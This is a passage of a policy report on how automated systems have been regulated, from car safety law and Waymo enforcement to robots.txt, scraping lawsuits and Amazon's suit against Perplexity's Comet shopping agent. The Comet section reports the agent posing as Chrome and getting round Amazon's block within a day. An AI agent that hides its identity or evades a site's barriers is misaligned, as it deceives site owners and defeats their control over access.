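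### Lawsuits and engineers' standards

Courts put some early pressure on carmakers. Donald MacPherson was driving his Buick when the wooden spokes of one wheel broke, and the car collapsed and threw him out. He had bought the car from a dealer, and Buick had bought the wheel from a supplier. An injured buyer could usually sue only the seller he had a contract with, so Buick argued that it owed MacPherson nothing. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court ruled that if a maker can foresee that a product will endanger its users when carelessly built, it owes those users a duty of care, whether or not they bought the product directly from the maker.

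Courts in other states gradually adopted the rule. But the victim still had to show that the maker had been careless, which was easier to do for a rotten wheel than for a deliberate design choice. As late as 1966, a federal appeals court held in *Evans v. General Motors* that carmakers had no duty to design cars that protected people in collisions, because collisions were not part of a car's intended purpose. Another appeals court rejected that view two years later.

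Engineers' societies set standards for cars too, mostly for the industry's convenience. From 1910 the body that became the Society of Automotive Engineers standardised grades of steel and many parts, including screw threads and spark plugs. It cut the number of lock washer types in use from about 800 to 16. Small carmakers gained the most, because they bought their parts from outside suppliers and could now switch between them. Companies had a selfish reason to follow these standards, just as drivers have a selfish reason to keep right.

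Carmakers had less reason to pay for safety. According to *A Moment in Time* (Weingroff, 2021), a history for the Federal Highway Administration, Ford advertised a car with a "Lifeguard Design" in 1956, and the industry stopped using safety to sell cars when that car sold badly.

### Ralph Nader and the Act of 1966

Ralph Nader, a lawyer who had been a consultant to the Labor Department, wrote *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965). The book blamed carmakers for deaths that safety campaigns had blamed on the driver, "the nut behind the wheel". Nader divided a crash into two collisions. First the car hits something, and then the people inside hit the car. Drivers would always make mistakes, so he wanted cars to protect them in the second collision. He also claimed that the Chevrolet Corvair, made by General Motors (GM), tended to swing out at the rear and roll over.

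Nader also criticised the network of safety organisations in his book. According to Weingroff, Nader claimed that carmakers and insurers funded these bodies because slogans about careful driving cost less than safer cars. He also accused insurers of having known about unsafe designs for years while carmakers confidentially compensated them for some claims. If so, insurers had less reason to demand safer cars than their losses suggested.

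GM made Nader famous by having him investigated. Private detectives questioned his friends and relatives, and in February 1966 two men followed him into a Senate office building. GM's president apologised at a televised hearing the next month. Congress then made President Johnson's bill much stricter, according to the Association of Centers for the Study of Congress, and no member of either chamber voted against it. In *Remarks at the Signing*, Johnson (1966) said 50,000 people had died on the roads the year before.

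The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act let a federal agency set minimum safety standards for every new car. Carmakers kept control of styling, price and engineering, and they certified their own cars as meeting the standards instead of waiting for an official to approve each model. But they could no longer leave out seat belts or a collapsible steering column to save money. They also had to tell owners about safety defects. Where a federal standard existed, a state could not impose a different one on the same aspect of a new car's performance.

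The federal government regulated cars but left operating rules and the regulation of drivers to the states. Harry Truman had tried as a senator to pass federal laws on registration and licensing, and told a 1946 conference that Congress had not been ready to interfere with what were seen as state powers, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. A second Act in 1966 offered the states money for safety programmes without taking over their traffic laws.

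### Deaths per mile before and after the Act

About 5.5 people died for every 100 million vehicle miles on American roads in 1966. Weingroff gives a rate of 4.1 for 1973, when total deaths peaked at 55,600, and 1.10 for 2019. The rate fell by about 80% in the 53 years after the Act.

The rate had also fallen before the Act, from about 24 in 1921, a drop of 77% in 45 years. It fell by roughly 3% a year both before and after the Act, though it had crept up in the early 1960s. A simple before-and-after comparison is therefore weak evidence of the Act's effect. The Act may still have helped, because the easiest improvements may have come before it. Motorways with separated carriageways, better emergency medicine and tougher drink-driving laws also saved lives after 1966.

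Federal researchers tried to isolate the effect of the cars themselves by estimating how many lives each safety device had saved, and in 2015 they put the total at 613,501 between 1960 and 2012. That total includes lives saved by devices that some carmakers would have fitted without a law. Seat belts accounted for more than half of the lives saved. A product rule required carmakers to install them, but many people left them unbuckled until states adopted an operating rule that required people to wear them.

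### Britain moves responsibility to an authorised company

A driverless car has no human driver to test, fine or imprison. The company that writes the software decides when the car yields and how fast it goes, so the company is in effect both maker and driver.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with this by requiring a company to take responsibility for how a car drives before the government authorises the car to drive itself. This company, called the authorised self-driving entity, must have a good reputation and enough money to meet its obligations. The car must drive at least as safely as a careful and competent human driver.

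Under the Act, someone in the driving seat while the car drives itself is a "user-in-charge". If the car runs a red light, that person commits no offence, and the government can withdraw the authorisation, fine the company or order it to fix the problem. The person must still insure the car and make sure children wear seat belts. If the car can't continue, it signals the person to take over, and after a set period the person is responsible for the driving again. For a car with nobody in charge on board, such as a robotaxi, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The Act also makes it a crime for companies to hide safety information from the government.

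Under an earlier Act of 2018, the car's insurer pays the injured person first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, much as Massachusetts insurers did from their policyholders after 1927. The injured person therefore does not have to prove that the maker is legally liable for a fault in the software.

The new system depends on detailed regulations. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027, and planned to allow small commercial pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026.

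### California replaces the traffic ticket with a notice

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, near San Francisco, saw a driverless car make what they believed was an illegal U-turn. The car belonged to Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. The police could not ticket the car, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Self-driving cars could receive notices of traffic violations under new law*.

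California had already passed a law to fill this gap. The San Francisco assemblyman Phil Ting first proposed to hold makers liable for violations in the ordinary traffic courts. The body that sets policy for the state's courts objected. Jasperson (2024) explained on its behalf, in *Assembly Bill 1777 (Ting), as amended August 23, 2024*, that traffic penalties are "designed for individuals and not companies". A court can suspend a person's driving licence or take unpaid fines from wages, but a company has neither. The body also feared that tickets would pile up unpaid while the faulty software stayed on the road. It dropped its opposition once Ting removed the courts from the bill.

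Since 1 July 2026, a police officer has been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" instead. The officer leaves it where the car's registration papers are kept, or gives it to a company representative at the scene. The company must send the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer saw a danger to others. A company that fails to do so can lose its permit, according to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026).

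The statute, reproduced in Public.law's *Vehicle Code section 38752*, lets the company contest the notice and creates no presumption that the car is unsafe. It covers local traffic ordinances as well as state law. But the notice carries no set penalty, and police don't have to send the DMV a copy, so the state relies on the company to pass it on. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) pointed out that it was unclear how police could check whether the company had done so.

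Fines might not have done much more. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of automated vehicles, told ABC7 News, in *Driverless cars can now get citations*, that a ticket of several hundred dollars means little to a big company, but that keeping score might be enough if somebody acts on the score. Parking tickets in San Francisco support his point about fines. Cities could already fine driverless cars for bad parking because a parking ticket goes to the vehicle's owner. Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, reports that Waymo received about 8,300 tickets in San Francisco between January 2025 and July 2026, totaling $957,008.

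That is about $115 a ticket. Waymo was giving a million rides a month in California by late 2025, so the fines come to roughly five cents a ride, or ten cents if only half the rides were in San Francisco. Waymo says it is working on its parking. But a company that gains more than ten cents a ride by stopping illegally would lose money by obeying the rule.

The California DMV has a stronger penalty because it controls whether the cars may drive at all. Its regulations forbid a company to deploy automated vehicles on public roads until the department approves its application. Before April 2026, the department could only suspend or revoke a company's permit. It can now also impose narrower limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

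On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from every freeway in the state. The order followed several incidents, including one in which three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a closed stretch of Route 101. The department found "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026). Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt and nothing had been hit. It also paused freeway rides in its other markets, which the order did not cover, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Its cars still use ordinary streets. The order resembles the suspension of a driving licence, except that it applies to a whole fleet.

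Federal product law now also covers driving behaviour. In June 2026 Waymo recalled thousands of cars to install software that would keep them out of construction zones. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts six Waymo recalls, including one over flooded roads and one over stopped school buses. In 1926, passing a stopped school bus would have been the driver's offence. When a driverless car does it, it is also a product defect, which the company can try to correct in every car with one update.

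California's new rules also opened the state's roads to heavy driverless trucks. In August 2026, the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, announced a lawsuit asking a court to repeal the truck rules, arguing that the DMV did not properly study the consequences before making them (Teamsters, 2026).

### San Francisco's dispute over robotaxis

California divides authority over robotaxis between two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether the cars may drive, and the California Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry paying passengers. State law generally keeps traffic rules uniform, so a city can't make its own unless the state lets it.

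In a January 2023 letter, San Francisco's county transportation authority asked the commission to reject Waymo's request to run a commercial service across the city. According to the California State Assembly, the letter described 911 calls about cars that had stopped in traffic for a few minutes to hours. Many of the stops were on streets with buses or cycle lanes, or on the 12% of streets where more than 68% of severe and fatal crashes happened. The authority thought the calls were only a fraction of the incidents, because most were late at night and few people would think to call 911 about a stationary car.

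The commission nevertheless approved round-the-clock service by Waymo and its rival Cruise in August 2023. Within days, Cruise cars had blocked emergency crews and collided with a fire engine, and the DMV persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged her 20 feet. The DMV took away Cruise's driverless permits after claims that the company had concealed the dragging when it showed officials video of the crash, and Cruise never ran a driverless service again.

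Both sides had reasonable arguments. Since federal reporting began in 2021, companies across the country had told the road safety agency of 218 crashes involving injuries, seven of them serious, and two deaths. By the usual measure of road safety, the state had little reason to stop the cars. But crash figures don't include a robotaxi that blocks a fire engine unless there is a collision. The DMV learned of stalled cars mainly from social media and the news, and its 2026 rules require companies to report them.

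A power cut on 20 December 2025 darkened traffic signals across about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treated each dark signal as a four-way stop, as the law requires, but many sent requests for staff at the company to confirm that it was safe to go, and the staff couldn't keep up. The California State Assembly reports 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor eventually called the company's chief executive.

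*Make Room for Robots*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that traffic law deals with one vehicle at a time. A human driver who hesitates at a traffic light that is out delays traffic at one junction, but cars that share software may hesitate at many junctions at the same time. Koopman called the episode a failure of operational management, because no single car had broken the vehicle code.

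Complaints from San Francisco's safety officials led the state legislature to pass Ting's law, which created the notices and lets local emergency officials clear driverless cars from an area within two minutes. Companies must also answer emergency crews within 30 seconds.

| Matter | Who decides | What San Francisco can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driving without a human on public roads | DMV | Comment on rules and report problems |
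| Carrying paying passengers | Public Utilities Commission | Object to an application |
| Moving violations | DMV | Have its police issue notices |
| Parking violations | The city | Fine the company |
| Emergencies | Local emergency officials | Order the cars out of an area |
| Pick-ups at the airport | The airport, which the city owns | Refuse a permit or attach conditions |

The last row shows how much ownership matters. The city could not keep Waymo off its streets, but the company needed the airport's permission to carry passengers there. Waymo (2025) told the commission in September 2025 that the airport had given it a ground transportation permit.

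Other cities have had as little say over their streets. In November 2025 the DMV let Waymo operate across the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* approved an updated passenger safety plan for the larger territory in August 2026. A 2024 bill would have let California cities license robotaxis, but it never reached a final vote. Texas has barred its cities from regulating automated vehicles since 2017, so when Waymo's cars failed to stop for school buses in Austin, the city could not order them off the streets. In Britain, by contrast, a driverless service that resembles a taxi needs the consent of the local body that licenses taxis, under the 2024 Act.

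One argument for pre-emption is that a car can pass through ten cities in an hour, and motorists in the 1920s had good reason to complain about rules that changed at every boundary. But a state can make the rules for speed and signals uniform and still let a city decide how many robotaxis may wait outside its busiest pier.

### Local permits for delivery robots

Cities have had more freedom to regulate the small robots that carry food along pavements. In 2017, San Francisco allowed tests of only nine robots citywide, with at most three per company. Los Angeles now sets speed limits and weight caps and requires accessible signs and data sharing, according to Issues in Science and Technology. The city had already developed similar rules for scooters and street vendors. Toronto, Knoxville and Jackson banned delivery robots from pavements and cycle lanes.

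Chicago allowed a pilot of delivery robots in 14 neighbourhoods. By mid-April 2026, more than 4,300 people had signed a petition to pause it, and over a quarter of them had reported incidents, including collisions and robots that blocked wheelchairs. Two robots crashed into bus shelters in March, according to the GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026). One alderman had already announced that he would block further expansion in his ward. The petitioners were not a random sample of Chicagoans, but they could complain to an official who had some power to act.

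States can take this power away too. Virginia passed the first state law on delivery robots in 2017, and Starship, a company that makes them, helped write it. Currier notes on a technology ethics blog that Pennsylvania classed the robots as pedestrians in 2020, which made it easier for companies to use them in its towns. Pedestrian status gives a robot a claim to the pavement that a food cart lacks. Like the motor clubs in the 1920s, companies that found city rules inconvenient had a reason to go to the state.

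Cities have even less control over drones, because the federal government regulates flight, but they can still regulate what happens on the ground. Princeton, Texas, used ordinances to limit the hours of drone delivery hubs.

### What a city could require of software agents

An AI agent that books a restaurant table does not use a city's streets, so most traffic powers don't apply to it. A city has more control over its own websites, where residents reserve tennis courts, apply for building permits and pay fines. Its position there is like that of San Francisco's airport, because it owns something that agents would use. It could require an agent to disclose that it is software, name the resident it acts for, and keep within a limit on the number of bookings.

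In 2024 golfers in Los Angeles complained that brokers were grabbing tee times on the city's booking system and reselling them. The city introduced a non-refundable deposit of $10 per player. The deposit works without the city having to tell whether a person or a program made the booking. It makes hoarding expensive, but golfers who show up pay nothing extra because it counts toward the fee. The same rule would discourage an AI agent from reserving six courts for one user and cancelling five.

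A city would need to be more careful than a shop about blocking agents. Shops can largely choose their customers, but a resident may have nowhere else to get a building permit. Some people with disabilities may also find it easier to have an agent fill in a form than to do it themselves. Limits on the number and speed of requests would prevent most overload without refusing anybody service.

Cities could go further through the conditions they set on purchases. Issues in Science and Technology recommends that cities use contracts and permits to make robot operators report incidents, reveal how many people supervise the machines remotely and limit the data they keep. A city buying an agent to answer residents' questions could ask for the same, along with a log of every action the agent takes. The GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies started by San José, already publishes a standard contract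 and a disclosure form for companies that sell AI to governments. A small town would be unlikely to get such terms alone, but a supplier may accept them if hundreds of agencies ask for the same ones.

The third power is over local businesses. A city may be unable to regulate a developer in another state, but it can regulate the shop, employer or landlord that uses the software. San Francisco in 2024 and Seattle in 2025 banned landlords from setting rents with software that draws on competitors' private data. RealPage, which sells such software, sued the city of Berkeley in April 2025 over a similar ban, arguing that the ban violated free speech. A city could also use business licences to regulate how businesses use AI agents, for example by requiring a hotel to honour a price its agent had quoted.

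New York City's experience shows how hard such rules are to enforce. Since 2023 the city has required employers that screen job applicants with automated tools to have the tools audited for bias and to tell the applicants. City officials reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, but state auditors reported in December 2025 that they had found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. These measures are evidence of what cities can do, but none was written for AI agents, so they don't show that any city has yet set good terms for agents.

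### How cities fare on the four tests

Cities can exclude agents from their own sites and contracts, but they don't control any point that all online trade must pass through. An agent that Chicago excludes can still buy from shops in Chicago. A state can also override a city's rules, as several have done for robotaxis. California's 2025 law on frontier AI bars new local rules on how developers manage catastrophic risks, but it doesn't affect the terms a city sets for its own booking site.

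A city can see little of what AI agents do outside its own systems. San Francisco knew about stalled robotaxis because people saw them and called 911, but passers-by can't see an agent defrauding a homeowner. A city might learn of such fraud from complaints to its consumer office, but only after the damage was done, and only if the victim realised that software was involved.

Cities bear some of the losses. San Francisco paid the dispatchers who waited on hold, and a city whose permit site crashes under automated requests has to fix it. Cities lose much less when an agent overcharges a resident, so they have little financial reason to look for that kind of harm.

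The main advantage of cities is accountability. A resident can vote out a mayor, speak at a council meeting or sue the city. Customers generally have no such powers over a network company. But only a city's residents can vote there, and an AI agent's victims can live anywhere. When a Waymo car blocks a San Francisco street, most of the people stuck behind it can complain to an official they helped elect. If an agent working for a San Francisco business cheats a customer in Ohio, the customer has no vote in San Francisco, and officials there may hear mostly from the business.

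## Rules for automated visitors to websites, 1994 to 2023

A city that limits bookings on its own website is using a power that every website owner has. Owners have tried to control automated visitors since the early 1990s. The first such visitors were robots, also called crawlers or spiders, which follow links from page to page and copy what they find. The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994) describes some robots that swamped servers with rapid requests and others that opened pages where a visit had an effect, such as casting a vote.

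### A text file for robots

Martijn Koster, who worked at the British software company Nexor, proposed a remedy after crawlers overwhelmed his own site. Koster (1994), in *Important*, a message to a mailing list of web developers, started from the position that robots "exist and will never go away". He asked readers not to argue about whether they were good or bad. Under his proposal, a site owner would put a plain text file called robots.txt on the server to tell robots which pages to leave alone. The standard's shortest example has three lines:

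```
# go away
User-agent: *
Disallow: /
```

The first line is a comment for human readers. The second names the robot that the rule applies to, and the asterisk means all robots. The third gives the beginning of the addresses that those robots should not fetch. Every address on a site begins with a slash, so this rule covers the whole site. A robot that follows the standard downloads robots.txt first, looks for rules under its own name or the asterisk, and skips any address that matches. If a site has no robots.txt, the robot may fetch any address on it.

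Koster admitted in his text that the standard was "not enforced by anybody". Even so, Koster (1994) reported in *ANNOUNCE* that most working robots already followed it by July 1994 or had promised to.

One reason robot authors complied with robots.txt was that most of them had agreed to the text on their own mailing list. Compliance also took little effort, since it required one extra download per site and no new software on the server. Koster (1996), in *Evaluation of the Standard for Robots Exclusion*, stressed this simplicity and opposed most proposals to add features. The file often helped the robots too, because many excluded pages were temporary or belonged to endless trees of generated pages that were useless in an index. To that extent, robots.txt solved a coordination problem, much like a rule to keep right.

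Robot authors also cared what their colleagues thought. When one developer warned in October 1994 that his spider would hit a server "fairly hard", Roy Fielding of the University of California, Irvine, called this "just plain irresponsible" (quoted in Connolly, *No Nasty Robots!*, 1994). Koster's guidelines on The Web Robots Pages advised authors to include an email address in their robot's requests and to announce the robot before running it. He also kept a public list of known robots, which worked a little like a register of number plates, although a robot could give a false name. Sites could later check the names of major crawlers, such as Google's, by looking up the internet address a request came from. Some developers eventually began to sign their requests cryptographically.

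By 1996, robots customarily waited at least 30 seconds between requests to the same server. Koster thought this was too fast for some sites and too slow for others.

### What the 2022 standard left voluntary

Robots.txt remained a custom for 25 years, and developers interpreted it in slightly different ways, as Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019) explained. In September 2022 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published a formal version, *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (RFC 9309), by Koster, Illyes and colleagues. Koster's three co-authors worked at Google, whose search engine depends on crawling. As with the vehicle code of 1926, a business that the rules would govern helped draft them.

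RFC 9309 settled many details of how crawlers should use robots.txt. If two rules conflict, the crawler follows the one that matches more of the address. It should not use a saved copy of the file for more than 24 hours. If the file doesn't exist, the crawler may visit everything, but if a server error prevents it from getting the file, it must not visit any part of the site.

The word "must" here applies only to developers who choose to follow the standard. Koster and colleagues wrote that crawlers are "requested to honor" the rules, which "are not a form of access authorization". They told site owners who need real protection to use something like a password, and warned that listing a private page in robots.txt shows everyone where it is.

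The standard also left some doubt about which programs it covers. The 1994 text defined robots as programs that retrieve linked pages one after another. RFC 9309 applies to "crawlers" and gives search engines as the example. Neither clearly includes a program that opens a single page because a person has just asked for it.

### eBay sues for trespass

Robots.txt did little to stop a company that made money by ignoring it. Bidder's Edge, a firm with 22 employees, let shoppers search more than a hundred auction sites at once. About 69% of the items in its database came from eBay. The U.S. District Court for Northern California said in *eBay, Inc. v. Bidder's Edge, Inc.* (2000) that the company's robots visited eBay about 100,000 times a day. A single robot that waited the customary 30 seconds between visits would have made 2,880 a day.

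eBay and Bidder's Edge had tried to agree on a licence in 1999 but disagreed about how Bidder's Edge would search the site. eBay wanted it to search only when a Bidder's Edge user asked for something, which would have reduced the load and kept the results current. Bidder's Edge wanted to copy the listings continually. eBay therefore objected to bulk copying but was willing to accept roughly the kind of visit that an AI agent makes today.

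When the talks failed, eBay blocked 169 internet addresses. Bidder's Edge switched to proxy servers, which are other people's computers that pass requests along and hide where they came from. eBay could not block all of these without turning away real customers. In 1997 Kimbo Mundy, a co-founder of Bidder's Edge, had noted in an email that early shopping agents had checked each site's robots.txt and stopped if asked, as the big search engines still did.

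In May 2000 the judge ordered Bidder's Edge to stop while the case continued. He relied on trespass to chattels, an old legal claim against people who interfere with someone else's movable property. The public could visit eBay, but its servers were private property and eBay had given notice that these robots were not allowed.

eBay had a harder time showing damage. Bidder's Edge made between 1.1% and 1.5% of the requests to eBay's site, and eBay could not point to a crash or a lost sale. eBay estimated its loss over ten months at $61,804 at most, about a fifth of a cent per visit, and the judge thought even that calculation was flawed. He reasoned instead that Bidder's Edge had used capacity that belonged to eBay, and that other companies would copy Bidder's Edge if he let the crawling continue. Twenty companies crawling at the same rate would have made requests equal to 20% to 30% of eBay's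 traffic at the time.

The order let eBay exclude robots from a site that anyone could view, though Bidder's Edge could still collect listings by hand. The judge admitted that the court was "poorly suited" to decide how much open access would serve the public best, so nobody weighed the interests of shoppers who wanted to compare prices.

Bidder's Edge closed in 2001 and dropped its appeal, so no higher court reviewed the order. In 2003 California's Supreme Court ruled in Intel v. Hamidi that a trespass claim of this kind requires actual damage to the computer or interference with how it works. After that, owners in California had little chance of winning a trespass claim against a robot that did not strain the server.

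### Facebook withdraws its permission

Power Ventures ran a website that showed people their contacts from several social networks on one page. Users gave it their Facebook passwords. In December 2008 it offered $100 to the first 100 people who brought in 100 friends, and the promotion sent more than 60,000 emails through Facebook's system. Facebook wrote to Power demanding that it stop, then blocked its IP address, but Power switched addresses and continued.

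Facebook sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the US anti-hacking statute, which forbids access to a computer without authorization. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided the appeal in *Facebook, Inc. v. Steven Vachani* (2016), better known as Facebook v. Power Ventures. It held that Power broke the law only after it received the letter. Until then, Power could reasonably have thought that its users' consent was enough.

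The judges compared Power to a man whose friend lends him the key to a safe-deposit box. If he brings a shotgun to the bank and the bank bans him, he can't come back just because he has the key. He needs permission from both the friend and the bank. The comparison makes the rule sound narrower than it is, because a shotgun endangers everyone in the bank, while a website owner doesn't have to show that the visitor is dangerous.

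The court limited the rule in other ways. Breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the Act, and neither does getting round a blocked address, since a blocked visitor may not know about the block or may think a flatmate caused it. The court also threw out the damages, which included about $3 million for misleading emails, and told the trial judge to count only what happened after the letter.

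The decision let owners of password-protected sites shut out a service by sending it a letter, even if their own users had authorized the service. AI agents also act with a user's consent, and Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* describes how Amazon invoked the Act in 2025 when it sued over Perplexity's shopping agent. But an owner can shut out a service this way only if it knows where to send the letter.

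### LinkedIn and pages that anyone can read

The data company hiQ copied public profiles from LinkedIn, the professional networking site. It used them to predict which employees might leave their jobs and sold the predictions to employers. In May 2017 LinkedIn sent hiQ a letter much like the one Facebook had sent to Power. Unlike Power, hiQ sued first, and a trial judge ordered LinkedIn to give hiQ's robots access while the case went on.

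The Ninth Circuit upheld that order in 2019 and, after the Supreme Court told it to reconsider, again in *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corporation* (2022). It reasoned that access can be "without authorization" only where people normally need authorization. Under that reasoning, a letter can't make it unauthorized to visit a page that anyone can read without a password. Power Ventures lost because the data it took was behind passwords.

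This decision was preliminary, and the court found only that hiQ had raised "serious questions", partly because hiQ would probably have gone out of business without the data. LinkedIn had also been developing a similar product, which cast doubt on its motives. Still, the decision made it harder to use the CFAA to protect public pages, at least in the western states.

LinkedIn did better with contract law. Its user agreement, which hiQ had accepted, banned automated copying. In November 2022 the trial court found that hiQ had broken the agreement by copying profiles and by using hired workers who created fake accounts, according to Proskauer's *Court Finds hiQ Breached LinkedIn's Terms Prohibiting Scraping* (2022). Bloomberg Law's *LinkedIn Scores Partial Win in Long-Running Data Scraping Feud* (2022) reported that the judge left some of hiQ's defences for trial, including its argument that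 LinkedIn should have acted sooner. LinkedIn's staff had attended hiQ's conferences since 2015, and one had won an award there.

The case never went to trial. hiQ had gone out of business, and the court had dissolved the order protecting its robots in August, as Morgan Lewis' *LinkedIn v. hiQ* (2022) notes. That December, hiQ agreed to a permanent ban on scraping LinkedIn in breach of its terms, whether logged in or not, according to Proskauer's *hiQ and LinkedIn Reach Proposed Settlement in Landmark Scraping Case* (2022).

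A contract can cover conduct that the anti-hacking law does not, but it binds only those who have accepted it. A company that reads public pages without opening an account may not have agreed to any contract. Even in the eBay case, it was unclear whether Bidder's Edge had accepted eBay's ban on robots.

### Legislatures write three narrow rules

Lawmakers wrote few operating rules for software in these years. In 1999 the commissioners on uniform state laws, the body to which Hoover's committee had sent its vehicle code, approved the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. By the end of 2023 every state except New York had adopted it. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts or responds without a person reviewing each step. Such a program can form a binding contract with a person, or with another such program even if no human knew about it.

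The drafters treated programs as tools, so whoever uses one is generally responsible for what it does. Their commentary acknowledged that future programs might act autonomously, and left courts to adapt the definition. The Act also lets a person cancel an order after mistyping or misclicking if the seller's program gave no chance to correct the error. This provision does not address errors made by the shopper's own software.

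No agency enforces this Act or needs to, because it helps both sides by making their deals valid, and courts apply it when a dispute arises. The other two laws, by contrast, tried to stop people from doing something profitable.

The federal Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016 made it illegal to bypass the technical controls that ticket sellers use to enforce their purchase limits. It applies to public events at venues that hold more than 200 people. The seller still sets the limit, but the government can punish those who evade it. By the end of 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had used the law once, in January 2021, against three New York ticket brokers that had allegedly used hundreds of fictitious accounts and hidden their internet addresses. The penalties came to about $31 million, but the brokers, like uninsured drivers a century earlier,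 could not pay in full, and the FTC settled for $3.7 million, about 12%.

California's 2018 bot disclosure law, which took effect in July 2019, forbids using a bot to deceive a person in California about the bot's artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The attorney general can enforce the law but appears to have announced no case under it by the end of 2023.

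Both laws are hard to enforce because a bot that works well looks like a person. Ticket sellers have the best evidence, but they collect their fees whether a fan or a broker buys the ticket. The laws may have led some companies to disclose their bots or stop using them, even though there have been few cases. But given the fines calculated earlier, a broker who expected one federal crackdown in seven years had little reason to stop.

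### An agent buys a raincoat in 2023

Chatbots that could browse the web appeared in 2023, and developers were beginning to build agents that could fill in forms. The existing rules would have given only partial guidance to an agent sent to buy a raincoat.

| What the agent does | What the rules already covered | What they left open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opens a public product page | Robots.txt, if the developer chooses to follow it | Whether an agent sent by one shopper counts as a crawler |
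| Logs in with the shopper's password | The shop can withdraw permission by letter | Whether the letter binds an agent that runs on the shopper's own computer |
| Passes for a human customer | California forbids some deception of people | Whether the agent must identify itself to the shop's software |
| Orders a coat | The contract can be valid without human review | Whether the shopper or the developer pays if it is the wrong coat |

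Court rulings were also most useful to website owners with money and time. eBay had to post a $2 million bond to get its court order, and Facebook waited eight years for its appeal ruling. A small shop could do little more than publish a robots.txt file and block suspicious addresses. The bot operators in these cases were also small, and Bidder's Edge, Power and hiQ all went out of business before their disputes ended. No court had yet tested the rules against a developer rich enough to keep fighting.

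## Websites and network companies decide which AI agents to admit, 2024 to 2026

Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company whose agent shops on Amazon for its users. The case gave a federal appeals court its first chance to apply the CFAA to an AI agent, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Amazon lost in that court in August 2026 but kept blocking agents, which a website can do without a court's permission. To block an agent, a site has to recognise it, and many sites leave that to network companies such as Cloudflare.

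### Amazon warns Perplexity, then sues

In November 2024 Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts it managed itself. Amazon's lawyer complained in the *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025) that customers could have trouble returning goods bought this way. According to the letter, Perplexity agreed to stop, and to keep AI agents out of Amazon's store until the two companies had settled on terms.

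Perplexity then built Comet, a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant, which works inside the customer's own Amazon account. Browsers normally send websites a line of text, the user-agent string, giving their name and version. Amazon objected in August 2025 that Comet was passing itself off as Google Chrome. It wanted the string to show when the Assistant was at work, and Perplexity refused. On 19 August Amazon put up a technical barrier. Within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got round it, according to Amazon's complaint, which PPC Land summarises.

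Amazon's Conditions of Use include Agent Terms that require agents to identify themselves. Amazon also insists that agents respect its decisions about what they may do, so it may turn away an agent that identifies itself. Amazon's letter to Perplexity set a deadline of 5 p.m. on Monday 3 November to comply. Amazon sued the next day under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law. Perplexity accused Amazon of "litigious bullying" (Digital Commerce 360, 2025).

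### How Comet shops on Amazon

The case came to depend on which computer talks to Amazon. The Assistant works through a cycle:

1. The user asks the Assistant for a raincoat.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the browser window and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers analyse the screenshot and send back an instruction, such as to click on the search box.
4. Comet carries out the instruction on the user's computer, which sends the request to Amazon.
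5. Amazon's next page loads on the user's computer, and the Assistant takes another screenshot.

Perplexity's servers can therefore guide the whole purchase without contacting Amazon. According to PPC Land, Amazon's expert conceded that Perplexity made no direct requests to Amazon's servers.

### Why the judges held that the shopper visited Amazon

On 9 March 2026 the trial judge, Maxine Chesney, ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon customers' accounts while the case continued. She followed the reasoning of Power Ventures, in which users' consent had not been enough once Facebook objected. A week later the Ninth Circuit put the order on hold before it could take effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported, and on 4 August it threw the order out.

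SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) sets out the appeal judges' reasoning. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization. The judges read "access" as entering the computer and "whoever" as a person or a company, and they held that the Assistant is only a tool. Since the requests came from the user's computer, the user had entered Amazon's servers with the tool's help. Perplexity had received screenshots and sent instructions, but the judges decided that this alone did not amount to entry. They reached the same result under the Californian law.

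The judges also worried that, if Perplexity had broken a criminal law, customers who used the Assistant might have helped it do so. Courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour, and the judges doubted that Congress had meant to make criminals of people who shop with an AI browser.

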